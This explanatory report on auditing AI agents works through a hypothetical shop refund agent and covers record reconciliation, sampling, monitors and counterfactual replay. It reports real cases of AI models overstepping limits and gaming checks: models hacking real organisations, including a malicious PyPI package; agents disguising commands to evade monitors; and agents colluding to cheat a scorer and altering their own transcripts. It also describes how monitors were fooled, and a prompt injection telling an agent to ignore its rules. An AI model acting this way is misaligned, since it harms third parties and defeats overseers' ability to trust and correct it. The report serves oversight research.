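The shop already has access to the payment company's statement, a record that its agent did not write. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing such records in both directions, as financial auditors do. The shop can check each refund in the log against the statement to see whether it was paid, and check each payment on the statement against the log to see whether the log is missing any.

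The shop should match individual payments by bank reference and amount, because totals can hide errors. Suppose the log and the statement both show 800,000 refunds, but three payments have no log entry and three log entries have no payment. The totals agree, yet the shop has six discrepancies to explain. Some may be harmless, such as a payment the agent requested just before midnight on the last day of the month.

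A discrepancy between two records doesn't show what caused it. In a hypothetical case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log passes its check and lists three emails, but the company's mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth through an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao and colleagues recommend having the mail server record which program sent each message. The refund agent already has its own credential, which rules out the last explanation as long as nobody else uses that credential.

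An operator could still alter its copy of a payment company's statement before showing it to anyone. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt and publish it, in encrypted form, to a Merkle log that outside witnesses also sign. The agent's operator could not forge the receipt, because it would not have the service's key. Services would have to adopt this scheme first, whereas an auditor can already ask the payment company for a statement.

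The model provider's copy serves as the independent record of the model's inputs and outputs. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their second log exactly. This check is possible only if the provider stores the calls.

Each outside record covers only part of the grinder decision. The payment company can confirm that £85 left the account, but it has no record of the note about 60 days. The model's provider may have a copy of the note, but it cannot confirm when the grinder arrived. The courier can supply the delivery date of 28 August, but if the driver entered the wrong date, the shop's log would match the courier's and both would be wrong.

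## Finding the decisions that need review

The shop now has a month of reliable records and one known mistake. At five minutes per request, one person would need nearly 50 years of full-time work to read all one million. The shop therefore has to choose which ones to read, and its method of choosing will affect what it finds.

### Random samples

A random sample can turn up a fault that nobody has thought of, and it also gives an error rate for the whole month. Suppose a clerk reads 300 requests chosen at random and finds that the agent decided every one correctly. If the agent's true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be:

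(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 decisions has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so if the sample is clean, 1% is the *95% upper bound* on the error rate. For clean samples of other sizes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions read.

One percent of a million is 10,000, so after 25 hours of reading, the shop still couldn't rule out 10,000 bad decisions. If the clerk read 30,000 requests and found no mistakes, the bound would fall to about 100, but the reading would take 2,500 hours, or a month's work for about 16 people.

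If the agent made 5,000 bad refunds in the month, a sample of 300 would have a 22% chance of missing them all. The shop is much more likely to find them if it samples where it suspects a fault. Only 20,000 of the month's requests arrived late. If the agent was approving one in four of those, a sample of 300 late requests would include about 75 bad refunds. If the clerk read the 300 and found no mistakes, the shop could put the upper bound at about 200 bad refunds among late requests. But a sample of late requests is no evidence about other faults, such as unfair treatment of customers who write in poor English, so the shop should also read a smaller general sample.

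These figures assume that the sample is random and that the clerk recognises every bad decision. The first 300 requests of October would be a poor sample, because they cover only about 13 minutes and came two days before the note about 60 days entered the agent's memory. If the clerk missed half of the bad decisions, the upper bound after finding none in 300 would double to 2%.

### Filters and complaints

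When the shop can already describe a fault, filtering the records takes far less work than sampling them. Ordinary software can compare the delivery dates in the full order records with the dates of the customers' requests, then list every late request that ended in a payment. The shop can remove the exceptions that staff allowed, because it recorded who authorised each payment. The remaining payments should be nearly all the refunds with the same fault as the coffee grinder refund.

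Searching the transcripts for words is less reliable. A search for "60 days" would find the runs where the agent read the bad note. It would miss a run where the agent wrote "two months", or one where it approved a late refund only because the delivery date was missing. It would also return runs where a customer mentioned 60 days and the agent correctly refused the refund.

Complaints from customers whom the agent wrongly refused can reveal faults that no one at the shop has imagined. They are less likely to reveal mistaken payments, because a customer who wrongly received £85 has little reason to complain.

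People also show displeasure without making a formal complaint. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to look for anything the assistant had done wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, the user made an ambiguous request that might have meant deleting only certain cells, and the assistant wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear when the user ran the macro and reported that all the data was gone.

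Doubling the rate helps, but reviewers still have a lot to read. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of these would, and the other 98% would be false leads.

### Monitors and rare faults

A monitor can read every transcript, which makes it attractive for faults too rare for a sample to catch. Its difficulty is false alarms. Suppose 10 of the month's million decisions are seriously bad, such as refunds sent to a stranger's bank account. A monitor catches 90% of bad decisions and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. It will catch 9 of the 10, but it will also flag about 10,000 sound decisions. The share of flags that are real is:

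9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.09%

The clerks would read about 1,100 flagged requests for each bad one they found. Reading all the flagged requests would take more than 800 hours, or about a month's work for five people.

The same monitor would do well against a common fault. If it detected the 5,000 bad late refunds equally well, it would flag 4,500 of them along with about 9,950 sound decisions, so nearly a third of its flags would be correct. The improvement comes entirely from the higher *base rate*, the proportion of decisions that are bad.

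A monitor tested on a collection in which half the cases are bad will seem to raise few false alarms, because the collection has relatively few sound cases to flag. When Sheahan measured how well AI models detected bad behaviour, the test set contained a larger share of it than real conversations do. The results are fair for comparing models, but a reviewer of real conversations should expect a larger proportion of flags to be false alarms.

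A second monitor can check what the first one flags. With the same accuracy, it would leave about 8 real cases and 100 false alarms, which a clerk could read in nine hours. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the same misleading sentence in a transcript causes both to misclassify a case, the second monitor adds little.

People can also dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on the tasks the company uses to train its models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A clerk reviewing an AI system's past decisions could easily make the same mistake after reading a thousand false alarms in a row.

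### Anthropic's search for break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. In each one, Anthropic had asked a Claude model to attack a simulated target and told it that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, the model did have access, and it broke into a real organisation's systems.

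The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, so waiting for complaints would not have worked.

The review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the three incidents involved six of those runs. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it acknowledges that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

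The review was also incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a batch of runs with internet access that the search had missed. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A more accurate monitor would not have helped, because the search never passed it those transcripts. The shop could make a similar mistake if it searched the agent's main log and forgot the requests a backup server handled during an outage.

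Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and the logs of subagents (agents started by other agents). Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed all of the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person about 450 years at five minutes each.

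The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others that were as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to test a search properly. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The first stage also depended on signs of internet access, so it could have missed a model that caused damage without going online.

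### Testing monitors on known incidents

Anthropic also ran its monitors over the first three incidents to learn which ones they would have flagged. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped once it identified the company as real.

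The table below gives Anthropic's reported results for two monitors. Auto mode is Claude Code's blocking monitor. The offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, using Claude Opus 4.8 for a first review and a second filter to check the result.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Would have blocked 55% | Would have blocked 7% |
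| Offline monitor, with the chain of thought | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Would have flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the chain of thought | Flagged about 50% | No figure given | Flagged nothing |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the worst of the three. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as a reason to allow the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

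For the internal research model, removing the chain of thought made the monitor less effective. The monitor would have caught that incident only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. Anthropic suggests that the tool calls and results alone may not have made it clear that anyone had been harmed. It therefore makes sense to run the monitor both with and without the chain of thought and review whatever either version flags, although this also means reading the false alarms from both.

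Anthropic thinks auto mode did poorly on the internal research model for a different reason: the run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's monitor is instructed not to block.

Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which it normally uses to stop customers from hacking with Claude, would have blocked all three incidents, but they reacted to the instructions for the exercise, before the models had done anything wrong. When Anthropic tested them on the models' actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, including many from before the models reached the internet. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in its cybersecurity tests because they flag so much of the intended work. For the same reason, the fact that they would have blocked these incidents is little evidence that they can tell harmful actions from intended ones.

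Some newer monitors, which block attempts to escape from a test environment, caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built them after these incidents to detect this kind of behaviour, so an incident their designers did not anticipate will be a harder test. Running a monitor only on known incidents also doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms in ordinary use. If the shop tested a monitor on the bad refunds it had already found, it should mix in several thousand valid ones.

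### OpenAI's review of coding sessions

OpenAI reviews the work of its internal coding agents after each session. In an early version of the system, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking received everything an agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. It sent the more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor found agents disguising commands to get around other monitors, calling copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

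OpenAI said that this system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a later three-week exercise in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, checked how much of the company's agent activity its monitoring reached. They examined OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff.

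Monitoring coverage varied with how people at OpenAI ran their agents. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the company's more powerful models through its Responses API, the estimate was 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. These figures describe the system on 21 July 2026, and OpenAI was already changing it.

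A gap in coverage may matter more than its size suggests. OpenAI attributed its estimated gap of less than 0.1% mainly to custom and local set-ups, and unusual set-ups are a likely place to find unusual behaviour. If the shop's monitor skipped every refund made through a new mobile app, the shop could not assume that those refunds had the same error rate as the rest.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layered monitoring the company had in place by October. The first layer uses *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The next layers are a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Layering makes sense given the base rates, because a check that takes little compute can cover everything while slower ones handle the few cases that remain.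 However, a case the first check misses may never reach the better ones.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI found the Hugging Face attack, someone still had to work out what more than a thousand agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attempt to do this in six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research.

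OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 discovered that they could leave messages in a shared store of downloaded software and used it as a message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they worked together on ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

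The investigators had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries, and once the investigators had pieced these together, they had more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. Many were millions of *tokens* long, tokens being the short pieces of text that models read and write. The investigators could trace a message on the board to the agent that wrote it and the agents that read it, and so follow how an idea spread.

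For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like that will mostly find agents that joined the attack, so it is a poor way to estimate how many declined.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose transcripts that contained the message board's address, whether or not the agent had attacked anyone, which let the investigators estimate how many agents took part. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

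### Missing and altered evidence

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times instead and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Their charts of the attack depend on these estimates. The estimates are probably good enough to show hundreds of agents changing course over an afternoon, but using them to decide which of two agents acted first would be risky.

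To find out how much evidence was missing, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity because most of them had small gaps. Some gaps appeared when an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, returned to an earlier state and wiped the recent part of the transcript.

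This check works like comparing the shop's log with the payment company's statement. It takes little work but isn't very precise. With 100 messages, an estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

It also can't account for messages the agents sent outside the board, either elsewhere in the same software or on outside services. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages sent through that software, a figure the investigators found plausible but did not check carefully. They judged from their scans of the transcripts that the outside services carried only a small minority of the relevant messages.

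By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made its copy of the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. The investigators found agents that had tried to edit or delete messages but found none that had succeeded. They thought it unlikely that anyone had changed the board in an important way, but they could not rule it out.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, were inaccurate because agents had altered the record of their own tool calls. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In the cases they saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

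The true figure is probably higher than 7%, because the AI classifier that counted the alterations missed several that the investigators already knew about, including some by the agent that had started the message board. Some alterations might also have been skilful enough to leave no trace in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues doubt this, because they would then expect to find others that were better hidden than the crude tests but still detectable, and they found none. Their argument is reasonable, but a second record that the agents could not reach would be stronger evidence.

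A classifier's instructions can also change the result a great deal. When the investigators used a strict classifier, it flagged about 20% of agents as having shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they were based on looser criteria that included some other ways of interfering with the scorer.

### AI analysts and their mistakes

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed large teams of other agents. The work used about $400,000 in free model credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. By the third visit, OpenAI was allowing the investigators to process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

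The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, much of it hard to understand, and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked selected passages by hand but acknowledge that they had to rely heavily on the analysts' judgement.

The analysts made some serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors. They believe a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found.

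The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it said the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

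Anthropic's offline monitor failed in much the same way when it accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. In both cases, a model judging a transcript gave too much weight to the explanation in it. The second opinion on the malicious change suggests that adding more analysts of the same kind may not help.

Another concern about GPT-5.6 Sol was that about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

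These problems affect some findings more than others. The investigators could check the scale of the communication by comparing the message board with the transcripts. Their account of how the agents reasoned and how well they cooperated depends more on which passages the analysts selected and how they summarised them. Wijk and colleagues warn that those summaries may make the agents seem better intentioned or better coordinated than they were.

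Even so, the investigators would have learned much less without the AI analysts, because they could not have covered the same material by hand in the time they had. A future investigation could reduce the risk by using analysts from more than one developer and by having some of them read only the agents' actions. People should also read a random selection of the original transcripts, including ones that the analysts considered unremarkable. This would be much easier for the shop than it was for METR, because the shop's transcripts are short. A clerk could compare a hundred of them with an AI analyst's summaries in little more than a day.

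## Replaying a decision to find what caused it

Either of the two suspicious entries in the grinder record, the memory note about 60 days or the order record with no delivery date, could have led to the refund. To find out which mattered, the shop can run the agent again from the same point, with and without each entry, and compare the decisions.

### Three kinds of replay

In *exact re-execution*, an engineer runs the agent again with the same inputs, tool results and random numbers, and tries to get the same output word for word. If this works, the record contains everything needed to reproduce the decision. Re-execution doesn't explain the decision, because the engineer hasn't changed anything. *Resampling* means running the model many times from a recorded point with fresh random numbers, to see how often it makes the same decision. *Counterfactual replay* is resampling after changing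 one thing in the record, to test whether that thing caused the decision.

Exact re-execution is hard to achieve, but an investigator can often manage without it. Random sampling is part of the difficulty, and an engineer can control it by fixing the temperature and the seed. Even then, the output can differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. A computer that kept three significant figures would get 100 for (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because it would round 100.4 down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round that up to 101. A model does a vast number of such sums. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and everything it writes afterwards may change too.

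Rounding changes a replay's result only if the server adds the numbers in a different order, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Companies that serve a model to many customers process several requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change that order. The result of the shop's replay can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

These differences may be rare in any one stretch of text, but they add up over a whole reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test in which thousands of outputs from OpenAI's API, generated with fixed seeds, diverged at only a few positions. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) compared four pairs of identical calls to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the pairs matched.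 On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched.

Engineers can remove the problem, but doing so adds overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software from Thinking Machines Lab that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, one model gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, at an overhead of about 61.5%, which another team later cut to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that this overhead may be why companies mostly keep such software for debugging and verification. *BlockLock* (2026) proposes keeping the batch size fixed instead and protecting only the requests that need it. But a replay is only sure to reproduce the original decision if the original run used the same software. If the shop switches it on only for the investigation, its replays will match one another but not necessarily the decision the agent made in October.

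Tools and models also change over time. Saved tool results protect a replay from changes to the tools, but the shop has no copy of the model, so it should run its replays before the developer retires the version that made the decision.

### Restoring the moment before the decision

To test a possible cause at step *t* of a run, an engineer restores the state just before that step, changes one thing, and runs the agent forward many times. The engineer then compares how often the outcome occurs with and without the change. In the grinder case, step *t* is the model's reply after the order lookup. The engineer loads the context exactly as the model received it and has the model generate the reply again.

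The replay can stop as soon as the model has replied. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this local version of the method, holding everything before the decision fixed, editing only the context, and comparing repeated samples of the next action. This takes much less computation than rerunning the whole task, and later events cannot affect the comparison. It is also safe because the shop's software counts any payment request from the model without carrying it out.

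Longer replays need to restore the state of the software around the agent as well as the context. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. With the reconstructed settings, 42 runs matched the originals. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the difference was trivial, such as the text of login tokens with different expiry times. When they compared only the databases and test results, resetting the generator added just four matches.

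Two runs can also produce the same results while their internal states differ. In one case, two replays produced the same text, database rows and test result. Liu and Lu then sent an identical password-reset request to both, and the two databases then differed because the random number generators had reached different positions.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into the same problem with saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored 24 states five times each. The five restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when 5% of tool calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. Saving the position of the random number generator fixed every case. An engineer who checked only that the copies agreed would miss the fault, so engineers should run at least one replay without edits and compare it with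 the original.

The shop can do a simpler version of this check by resampling the decision 100 times from the unedited record. If none of the resamples repeats the grinder refund, either the original decision was a fluke or the record is missing something that influenced it.

### Measuring the effect of the note

The effect of an edit is the change it makes to the probability of the outcome:

effect = P(outcome given the edit) − P(outcome given the original)

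Suppose the agent repeats the wrong refund in 62 of 100 resamples. The engineer deletes the note about 60 days, leaves everything else alone, and gets 18 wrong refunds in another 100. The effect is 0.18 − 0.62 = −0.44, a fall of 0.44. Its 95% interval is:

0.44 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 100) ≈ 0.44 ± 0.12

The true fall is therefore probably between about 0.32 and 0.56. With only ten resamples of each kind, the same proportions would give a range of roughly 0.06 to 0.82, which is too wide to be very useful.

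The right comparison is with the 62 resamples, not the original decision. The clerk chose the grinder refund because it was wrong, so the original decision's error rate is 100% by selection, and comparing against it would make the note look responsible for a fall of 0.82. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, studied conversations in which a model had done badly. They replaced one of its earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and replayed the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores averaged 0.148 higher than in the recorded conversations. For 40 conversations with one of the models, they also replayed the originals unedited, and the edit raised scores by only 0.085 more than the unedited replay did. The two figures cover different conversations, but the second comes from a fairer kind of test.

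Deleting a note also shortens the context and moves the text after it, which could affect the model whatever the note contained. A *placebo edit* tests for this. The engineer restores the 60-day note and deletes a harmless note of the same length, about gift wrapping. The agent now repeats the wrong refund in 58 of 100 runs. The fall of 0.04 has an interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it could easily be chance. This rules out the idea that deleting any note would have had the same effect.

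The placebo doesn't show why the 60-day note mattered. Perhaps any mention of returns makes the model more generous. The engineer could test this by changing only the "60" in the note to "30".

If the engineer tries 20 edits that do nothing, one may well appear to matter by chance, so the strongest result is worth repeating with fresh samples. When Li and colleagues repeated the tests behind 60 of their largest effects twice more, only 43 came out the same way all three times, even at a temperature of zero.

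The fall of 0.44 was also measured on only one request. Other customers' late refunds may have had other causes, so the shop should repeat the test on a random sample of those refunds. Testing fifty requests with 200 short runs each would take 10,000 model calls, about as many as the agent's customers generate in a working morning.

### Finding the step in a longer run

The grinder run was short, so there is little doubt about where the agent made its decision. In a run of 60 steps, an investigator first has to find the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a chain of causes. At each step, the agent's state consists of its instructions, its tools and the full message history. The model picks an action at random, with probabilities that depend on this state, and the environment returns a result. Both become part of the next state. When the run ends, a scoring rule gives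 the outcome a number between 0 and 1.

An investigator can intervene at a step in five ways: redraw the action, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step onwards. Deleting the shop's note is an edit to the history. Shah uses the redraw to search for the decisive step. The software keeps every action before a chosen step, has the model choose again at that step, and runs forward from there many times to see whether the bad outcome becomes less common.

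Redrawing a step can put the blame on the wrong step, because it also redraws every step that follows. If the agent made its real mistake at step 5, going back to step 3 gives it another chance to get step 5 right, so step 3 appears to be the cause. Shah therefore picks the latest step where redrawing still improves the chance of success by an amount distinguishable from zero.

In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The rule identifies the decision as the cause rather than the tool call that sent the money.

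In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) tried Shah's rule on an invented run of four steps. The second step looks something up, the fourth usually acts on it, and the first and third don't affect the outcome. Redrawing the first step had exactly the same effect as redrawing the second, because it redrew the second as well. The rule selected the fourth step in all 60 trials.

Mahale's method reuses the original random numbers for the later steps, so those steps change only if something they depend on has changed. It chose the second step in 52 of the 60 trials. Mahale doesn't conclude that either method is wrong. Shah's rule is meant to find the last point at which the outcome was still open, while Mahale's method is meant to find the step whose own action made the most difference. Anyone who reports "the cause" should make clear which of these they mean.

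Neither method can prove that a step was harmless. In about one in ten runs of Mahale's example, the decisive step had no net effect because its direct influence and its influence through the fourth step cancelled exactly. Redrawing a step also shows no effect when the model always does the same thing at that point. If the refund agent always requests payment after writing that a customer is within the returns window, redrawing the payment request will change nothing, even though no money would have moved without that request.

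### Two causes at once

Some runs fail only if two particular steps both go wrong. Suppose each step independently goes wrong 30% of the time when the model chooses again. Redrawing one step and keeping the other lowers the failure rate from 100% to 30%, so each step seems to account for 0.7 of the failure. Those shares add up to 1.4, which is more than the whole. Redrawing both steps lowers the rate to 9%, so together they account for only 0.91.

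Shah divides the total with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing credit among contributors. It corrects the steps one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the difference each one makes. In this example, a step is worth 0.7 if corrected first and 0.21 if corrected second, so its share is 0.455. Shah planted a two-step failure with the same total of 0.91 in an invented run and added a third step that did nothing. The software estimated the shares at 0.44, 0.45 and about zero. Long runs have too many possible orders to try them all, so the software samples some of them.

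The shop can apply the same arithmetic to its two suspicious entries. After the engineer deleted the note, 18 wrong refunds remained, which suggests that the missing delivery date matters too. Suppose the engineer tests all four combinations of the two entries.

| 60-day note | Delivery date | Wrong refunds in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Missing | 62 |
| Deleted | Missing | 18 |
| Present | Restored | 31 |
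| Deleted | Restored | 1 |

Correcting both faults lowers the rate by 0.61. Deleting the note lowers it by 0.44 if the engineer does that first and by 0.30 if she restores the delivery date first, so the note's share is the average, 0.37. The missing date accounts for the other 0.24. The note did more harm, but the shop has to correct both faults because either one alone would still produce many bad refunds.

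### Naming the cause without a replay

In most research on finding the cause of an agent's failure, a model reads the transcript and names the step that went wrong, without replaying the run. Researchers then compare its answer with a label. Who&When, an early benchmark of this kind from 2025, contains failed runs by teams of agents. The first models tested on it named the right step about 14% of the time. Later systems have reached 52% on one part of the benchmark and 28% on the other.

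A score like this can be misleading if the labels follow a pattern. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried blaming the last step of every run without reading the run. On three sets of customer-service runs, this guess was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and none of the methods they tested did better. Most of these runs failed because the agent gave up. Those runs contained no harmful action to blame, so the label marked where the agent stopped, usually the last step.

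The range of 67% to 96% comes from sets that Naagarajan and Streif built themselves, though other researchers have quoted it as if it applied to existing benchmarks in general. On Who&When, always naming the first, the middle or the last step was right no more than 16% of the time. More generally, many failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by one model and found only 66 (11%) in which some action had made the goal unreachable. The last-step rule did little better than chance when they scored it only on failures of that kind.

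Models trained on such labels can learn the pattern instead of how to attribute failures. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes models that had learned from a benchmark's labels and beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points. They relied on where one agent's reasoning stopped, and adding more reasoning beyond where it had stopped lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

Researchers can create failures with a known cause by inserting errors into successful runs. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 failed runs made this way, which includes only runs where the inserted error turned success into failure. The labels identifying the error that caused each failure therefore have a causal basis, although an inserted error may be easier to spot than one an agent would make by itself.

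In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp argued more broadly that anyone who claims something in an agent's history made it fail should test the claim by continuing the same agent from the same restored state, with only that thing changed. Reading the history cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely tends to be present when runs fail.

They illustrate this with a collection of attacks on AI agents. Replies from online services carried 84.9% of the attacks that succeeded, but they also carried the attack in 84.6% of all the tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not tell whether service replies were any more dangerous than local files. Similarly, finding the 60-day note in 90% of the shop's bad refunds would mean little if the note was also in 90% of the good ones.

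They list four useful kinds of edit. An investigator can correct an earlier error, insert a new one, substitute harmless text of the same length, or keep the words and change who appears to have written them. The shop could learn something from the last kind that it could not learn from deletion. If the sentence about 60 days misled the agent when it was in memory but not in the customer's message, the shop would know that its agent trusts memory too much.

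Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Broke the System?* for reading the transcript instead of replaying the decision. When several agents work together, changing one step alters later messages, tool results and plans, so different replays can point to different causes. They still define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have reversed the failure, but they have models judge from the log which step that was. Their objection is a good reason to run many replays, but not to skip them. If the replays keep pointing to different causes, there may be no single decisive step, and confidently naming one would hide that.

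Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet run the full experiment they propose, and applying their standard to every failure would take a lot of resources. A sensible compromise is to have people or models read transcripts and suggest causes, then use replays to test the suggestions that matter.

### Repairing the run

If correcting a step turns a failed run into a success, that is evidence that the step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model for three small corrections to each step of a failed run, and counts a step as a cause if at least one of its corrections leads to success. Across four benchmarks, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

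| Benchmark | Task | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 173 of 330 (52.4%) |
| MBPP | Short computer programs | 201 of 488 (41.2%) |
| SealQA Hard | Questions that need web searches | 32 of 146 (21.9%) |
| MedBrowseComp | Medical questions that need web searches | 149 of 335 (44.5%) |

These figures need some caution. The system ran the corrected programs, but for the web-search tasks a model only predicted whether the correction would have worked. The paper is inconsistent about which method was used for mathematics. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each web benchmark by hand and confirmed about 91% and 86% of them. The model suggesting corrections was also given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Without that answer, results on SealQA Hard were 21 percentage points worse.

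CausalFlow also doesn't compare its corrections with a placebo. If an agent had a 20% chance of succeeding on any fresh attempt, three useless corrections would produce at least one success 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and CausalFlow would identify a correct step as the cause of the failure.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses this problem with a test set in the simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock. A model reads a failed run, chooses one step and supplies one replacement action. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

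When the software replayed the agent's own action at a random step, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo rate to subtract, a worthless diagnosis would have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

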